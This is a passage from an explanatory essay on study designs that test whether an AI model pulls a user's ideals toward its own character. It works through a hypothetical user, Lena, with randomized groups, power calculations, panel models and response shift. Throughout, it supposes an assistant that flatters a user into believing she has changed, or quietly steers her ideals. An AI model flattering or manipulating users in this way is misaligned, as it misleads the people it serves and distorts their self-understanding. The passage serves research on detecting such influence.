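The part in brackets is how much closer the ideal has come to the person's present self. For Lena, it accounts for all 55 points.

Ranking the years by apparent progress can even put them in the wrong order. Each pair of numbers in the table below gives assertiveness first and accommodation second.

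| Lena's year | A1 | I1 | Apparent progress | Progress toward original ideal | Pull toward assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her ideal is replaced | (45, 85) | (50, 85) | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| She gets real help | (65, 70) | (80, 60) | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| The assistant flatters her | (75, 65) | (80, 60) | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Apparent progress is lowest in the year when the assistant really helped Lena. Measuring progress toward her original ideal corrects that error but introduces another, because it favours the year when the assistant only persuaded her that she was assertive. Lena supplies all the ratings, so the formulas can detect whether her ideal has changed but not whether she is wrong about herself.

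### What would count as evidence of manipulation

A pull of 55 points is suspicious because Lena's ideal moved a long way toward the assistant without bringing her any closer to her earlier aim. But there could be an innocent explanation, since she may have tried being assertive and disliked it, or decided to accept herself as she is. The assistant's profile was only 20 points from Lena's actual self in January, so if her ideal moved toward her actual self, it would also move toward the assistant, even if the assistant had no influence.

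Researchers could read the conversations to see whether the assistant gave Lena reasons to prefer tact or only softened her drafts and praised her restraint. They could also give the assistant the same situations from two invented users, one who wants to be more tactful and one with no stated aim. If the assistant recommended tact regardless of what users wanted, that would look more like Pygmalion influence.

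Judging influence over months or years requires examining the whole series of conversations. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a user who signals mental health problems ten times. Within one conversation, the signals may reflect curiosity, but spread over ten weekly conversations, they may indicate something more serious. Similarly, an assistant's repeated suggestions to be patient could matter more across many conversations than within one.

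The researchers could ask Lena's friends and colleagues about events they had seen, such as how often she turned down a request last month, because general impressions might just repeat what Lena has told them. If she rates herself at 75 for assertiveness and two colleagues have seen no change, flattery is a plausible explanation for her rating. Several people's reports would be safer than one, since the colleague who hands her work late may not welcome her progress.

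Researchers should also check her original goals, separating those she tried and failed to reach from those she gave up. They should ask when and why she gave them up, because giving up a goal after several attempts is different from losing interest the week after an assistant described it as risky.

The researchers could then ask Lena to stop using the assistant for four weeks, then reread the relevant conversations and her January answers and say whether she approves of the change and how it came about. If she no longer approved, that would count strongly against the influence. Continued approval would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a false belief can last longer than the conversation that produced it. A break from AI may also change how capable people feel, as Zhao and colleagues found. To account for this, researchers could randomly assign half the participants to take the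 break and ask everyone the same questions.

The case for manipulation would be strong if the assistant had favoured tact regardless of users' aims, Lena had never tested the new ideal, and she approved of it less once she saw how it arose. Even then, the study couldn't show that anyone intended to change her, so it could be evidence of manipulation in Klenk's sense but not in Susser and colleagues'.

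### What to compare the assistant with

Lena would have changed somewhat over a year even without an assistant, so researchers need to assign people at random to different groups. They can answer a different question with each comparison between groups.

| Comparison group | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| No assistant for personal matters | The overall effect of having one |
| Regular conversations with another person | Whether the effect is specific to AI |
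| Fixed text on the same subjects | Whether conversation adds anything to reading and reflection |
| An assistant with a different character | Whether the assistant's character determines the direction of change |

People in the group with no assistant may be tempted to use one anyway. Researchers could block the main services, as Zhao and colleagues did for two weeks, but a year-long block may be harder to maintain. A rule against discussing personal matters with an assistant would be easier to follow than a complete ban, though harder to check.

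A human partner would have to spend as much time with participants as the assistant does and cover the same subjects. Human partners also have their own ideals and habits, so researchers should measure their profiles too. The fixed text should take as long as the conversations. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people finished the text sooner.

Comparing assistants with different characters would probably be most informative. A blunt assistant might have a profile of (85, 40). Lena's original ideal was 25 points from this profile, and her later ideal of (50, 85) is 80 points from it. If she had used the blunt assistant and still ended up with that later ideal, the pull would be 25 − 80 = −55. Her ideal would have moved away from the assistant's profile, so the assistant's character would be a poor explanation for the change. But if people with the tactful assistant moved toward tact and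 people with the blunt one moved toward bluntness, ageing or a general rise in self-acceptance could hardly explain both shifts.

Researchers could set these characters with written instructions or with steering vectors like the ones Kirk and colleagues used. They should check early conversations before the main study. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that their model was escalating the emotional content of conversations, and they rewrote its instructions. A year-long study would need stricter ethical limits than a five-day one. Both characters should be ones people might reasonably choose, and participants should know from the start that the assistants differ.

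The analysis should compare everyone by assigned group, however much they used the assistant. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) explains why, using the month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues. People who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned the amount of use, so heavier use may not have been the cause. Lena, for example, might talk to her assistant more in the months when work is going badly.

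The same paper recommends that researchers decide, before seeing the results, what would count as a harmful change and why. This matters especially for ideals, because otherwise researchers could describe almost any new ideal as either growth or damage. They might decide, for example, to count a changed ideal as harmful only if the person disapproves of it after the break or it rests on a false belief.

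### Testing whether ideals converge

To measure convergence, researchers would average the distance between the ideals of every pair of people in a group. If this average fell further among people who shared an assistant than in the comparison groups, their ideals would have converged. The comparison is needed because more careful answers could also lower the average.

To avoid treating overlapping pairs as independent, as Li and colleagues did, researchers should estimate the uncertainty by resampling people, not pairs. They could use a method called the bootstrap:

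1. From each group, draw as many people as it contains, at random and with repeats allowed, keeping each person's earlier and later answers together.
2. Recalculate the average distances, leaving out the distance between two copies of the same person, which is always zero.
3. Work out how much more the average fell in one group than in the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

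If that range excludes zero, the groups probably differ in how much they converged.

This analysis should also treat the two assistant characters separately. Users of each assistant, tactful or blunt, might become more like one another while the two groups become less alike. Combining the groups could hide the convergence within each one.

### How many people the study needs

The required number depends mainly on the size of the effect. Let d be the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about:

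n ≈ 16 ÷ d²

The rule comes from the standard error of the difference between two averages, which is √(2/n) standard deviations with n people in each group. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) gives n = 15.7 ÷ d², which the rule rounds to 16 ÷ d².

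| Effect (d) | People per group | An earlier result of roughly this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | The shift toward personal values straight after a conversation |
| 0.2 | 400 | The rise in feelings of competence after giving up AI |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | The fall in loneliness after two weeks without AI |
| 0.034 | About 13,800 | The effect of eight weeks of covert political persuasion |

A study with 100 people per group could therefore detect an effect as large as the one Rahman and colleagues found within minutes, but would probably miss a smaller, lasting change. Stricter standards also require more people. For an effect of 0.3, the rule gives about 180 people per group, but Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 because they wanted a 90% chance of detecting it and adjusted for testing several outcomes.

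Detecting convergence can take more people than detecting a shift in the average. By a similar calculation, if scores on a single rating follow a bell curve, it takes about 700 people per group to detect a standard deviation that is 10% smaller in one group than in the other.

A realistic study might aim to detect an effect of 0.2 after a year. It would have five groups: a tactful assistant, a blunt assistant, a human partner, fixed text and no assistant for personal matters. Participants would answer the questionnaires twice at the start and then every three months. Half of those with an assistant would take a four-week break from it at the end. If 77% of participants stayed to the end, the study would need to recruit about 520 per group, or 2,600 in total. To detect an effect of 0.1, it would need more than 10,000.

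The human partners would be the most expensive part, because half an hour a week for 520 people comes to about 13,500 hours of conversation over a year. The researchers could make that group smaller and accept a less precise comparison, since the main test of whether an assistant pulls people's ideals toward itself is the comparison between the two assistant characters.

### Following people who choose their own assistants

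Few people would accept an assigned assistant for five years, so to study longer periods, researchers can follow people who choose for themselves. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), for example, examined how people's reasons for using AI were related to problematic use a year later. But heavy users differ from other people in many other ways, which makes it hard to tell what effect the assistant had.

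Psychologists have often used a cross-lagged panel model for this kind of data. Like the formula that Rusbult and colleagues applied to couples, it predicts a later score on one measure from earlier scores on that measure and another. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, explains that the results can mislead because they mix differences between people with changes within one person, and the two can show opposite relationships. For example, people who exercise regularly have a lower risk of heart attack, but a bout of intense exercise can cause one.

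A newer version, which *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) introduced, tries to separate the two. It is called the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, and it divides each score into three parts:

score = the group's average at that time + the person's usual difference from the average + the person's deviation at that time

Suppose the score is the distance between someone's ideal and their assistant's profile. The average in March is 50, and Lena's distance is usually 10 points above average. If hers is 55 in March, her deviation is −5, meaning that her ideal is 5 points closer to the assistant than is normal for her. The model does the same for how much she uses the assistant, and then relates the deviations over time:

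deviation in distance now = β × earlier deviation in distance + γ × earlier deviation in use + unexplained remainder

If γ is negative, people's ideals tend to be closer to the assistant than usual after periods when they used it more than usual. A second equation tests whether a change in someone's ideal comes before a change in use.

In *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, Du and Yu (2026) surveyed 387 Chinese literature students four times between February and November 2025. When a student's confidence in their creative writing fell below its usual level, they relied on AI for writing more than usual at the next survey (β = −.276). The opposite path, from reliance to lower confidence, was much weaker and not statistically significant (β = −.085).

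The study does not rule out that reliance harms confidence. Du and Yu calculated that it had only a 53% chance of detecting an effect as small as −.085, and that about 700 students would have given it an 80% chance. The result also became significant when they analysed only the 298 students who answered all four surveys, although the estimate barely changed. The stronger finding suggests that losing confidence in her assertiveness could lead Lena to use the assistant more, which a simple correlation would not reveal.

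The method needs many people and several rounds of questions. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* puts the minimum at three rounds, but three may be too few in practice. Mulder (2023), in *Power Analysis for the Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model*, simulated studies with a small effect of 0.10 and a target of 80% power.

| Share of variation that is stable between people | People needed with four rounds | People needed with five rounds |
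|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,300 | 1,100 |
| 50% | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| 70% | More than 2,000 | 1,600 or more |

With three rounds, even 2,000 people weren't enough in any of these cases. The last row is probably the most relevant, because ideals and value priorities normally change slowly. These simulations assumed perfect measurement and no dropout.

Even a large study of this kind can't establish cause by itself. The model removes stable differences between people, but not influences that come and go. If a new manager makes Lena anxious, she may use the assistant more that month and rethink her ideal over the next few months. According to *Inconclusive effects between executive functions and symptoms of psychiatric disorders*, a shared influence of this kind can produce a statistically significant effect where none exists.

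Researchers also disagree about whether they should always remove the stable differences. Defenders of the older model point out that many psychological theories concern longer-lasting differences, as *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* (Hamaker, 2023) notes. That objection has some force here, because if an assistant changed Lena's ideal before the study began and it then stayed the same, the newer model would count the result as her usual level, leaving no change to explain. The newer model is better suited to changes over a few months than to a lasting shift that has already happened.

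### Ratings whose meaning changes

Lena might rate her assertiveness at 40 in January and 35 in December, even though she refuses more work by then. She may have learned from practising refusals how often she used to give in, and so judge herself by a higher standard.

Researchers call this response shift. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* describes three forms. In recalibration, a person changes what counts as a high or low score. In reprioritisation, some parts of a quality come to matter more to them than others. In reconceptualisation, they redefine the quality itself, as Lena would if she came to think of assertiveness as saying no calmly rather than winning arguments.

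The term "response shift" dates from a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a programme intended to make them less so, yet in interviews they said the programme had helped. The researchers suspected that participants had changed their standard for dogmatism. They proposed a "then-test," in which people rate themselves after a programme and immediately rate how they were at the beginning. Both ratings should then use the same standard.

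The then-test is less reliable when the influence being studied may also change how people remember themselves. An assistant that has spent a year calling Lena a people-pleaser could make her remember being less assertive in January than she was. Researchers could supplement the then-test by asking everyone to rate the same short descriptions of fictional people each time they rate themselves. One might describe a woman who objects to extra work and then agrees to do half of it. If Lena rates this woman's assertiveness at 60 in January and 40 in December, Lena's standard for assertiveness has probably risen.

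Statistical checks can also help detect shifts in respondents' standards. Du and Yu tested whether their questions related to the qualities they were meant to measure in the same way at each survey, and found no sign of a change. But a check like this could miss a shift that affected every question equally.

### Dropout and software updates

People who drop out of a study can change its result. Suppose 100 people use an assistant and their ideals move toward it by 10 points on average. If the 20 people whose ideals moved furthest, by 30 points each, drop out, the average among the other 80 is only 5 points, half the true effect.

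Du and Yu lost 23% of their students by the last survey. They checked whether the students who left had differed from the rest at the start, and whether their confidence or reliance had changed differently between the first two surveys. Neither seemed to predict dropout. These checks are worth copying, though they can't rule out a change just before someone left. Researchers should also pay people to complete the final questionnaire even if they have stopped using the assistant, and offer a two-minute version to those who won't complete the full one.

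The assistant may also change during the study. If the developer released a more direct model in June, Lena's December ideal could reflect the influence of both models. Researchers could keep the same model for the whole year, which is easiest with an open model they run themselves. But by the end, they would be studying an assistant that most people no longer used.

Otherwise, they could record which version each participant used and measure M again after every update, using the same questions. They could also stagger the start dates. If some people began in January and others in April, a June update would reach them after different amounts of use, which would make it easier to separate the effect of the new model from the effect of time. If an update moved M from tact toward directness and users' ideals later changed direction too, the assistant's influence would become a more convincing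 explanation.

Taking part in a study may change people. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users who know researchers are recording their conversations may behave differently. Answering questions about their ideal self every three months could make people work harder toward it. All groups should therefore answer the same questions, and a few hundred extra people could answer only at the beginning and end to show whether the questions alone had an effect.

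### Who shares their conversations

Developers hold most long-term conversation records, so independent researchers often ask users to donate theirs, which can reveal things that a survey misses. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but among those who shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. Some of these conversations were role-play, so the second figure doesn't mean that nearly everyone was looking for a companion.

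Only 237 people, about a fifth of those surveyed, donated their conversations. The supplement to the published article, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, shows that donors were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves and had lower well-being than other participants. Its text also describes donors as more intensive users, but its regression table shows that more intensive users were less likely to donate. Participants could remove sensitive passages before sharing, which protected their privacy but may have removed the passages most relevant to their self-concept.

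Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences with a Heckman selection model. The model uses facts known about both donors and non-donors to estimate how likely each person is to donate, then uses that estimate to correct the analysis of the donated conversations. The correction is most reliable when at least one of those facts affects whether people donate but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The researchers used age, gender, being single and length of use, all of which could plausibly affect well-being too.

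A study of ideals could improve this correction by randomly offering some participants a larger payment for their conversations. The payment would affect who donates, but shouldn't affect whether someone's ideal has moved toward an assistant. Researchers could also compare the questionnaire results of donors and non-donors. If people like Lena, whose ideals had moved furthest, were the least willing to share their chats, the donated conversations would make the assistant's influence look weaker than it was.
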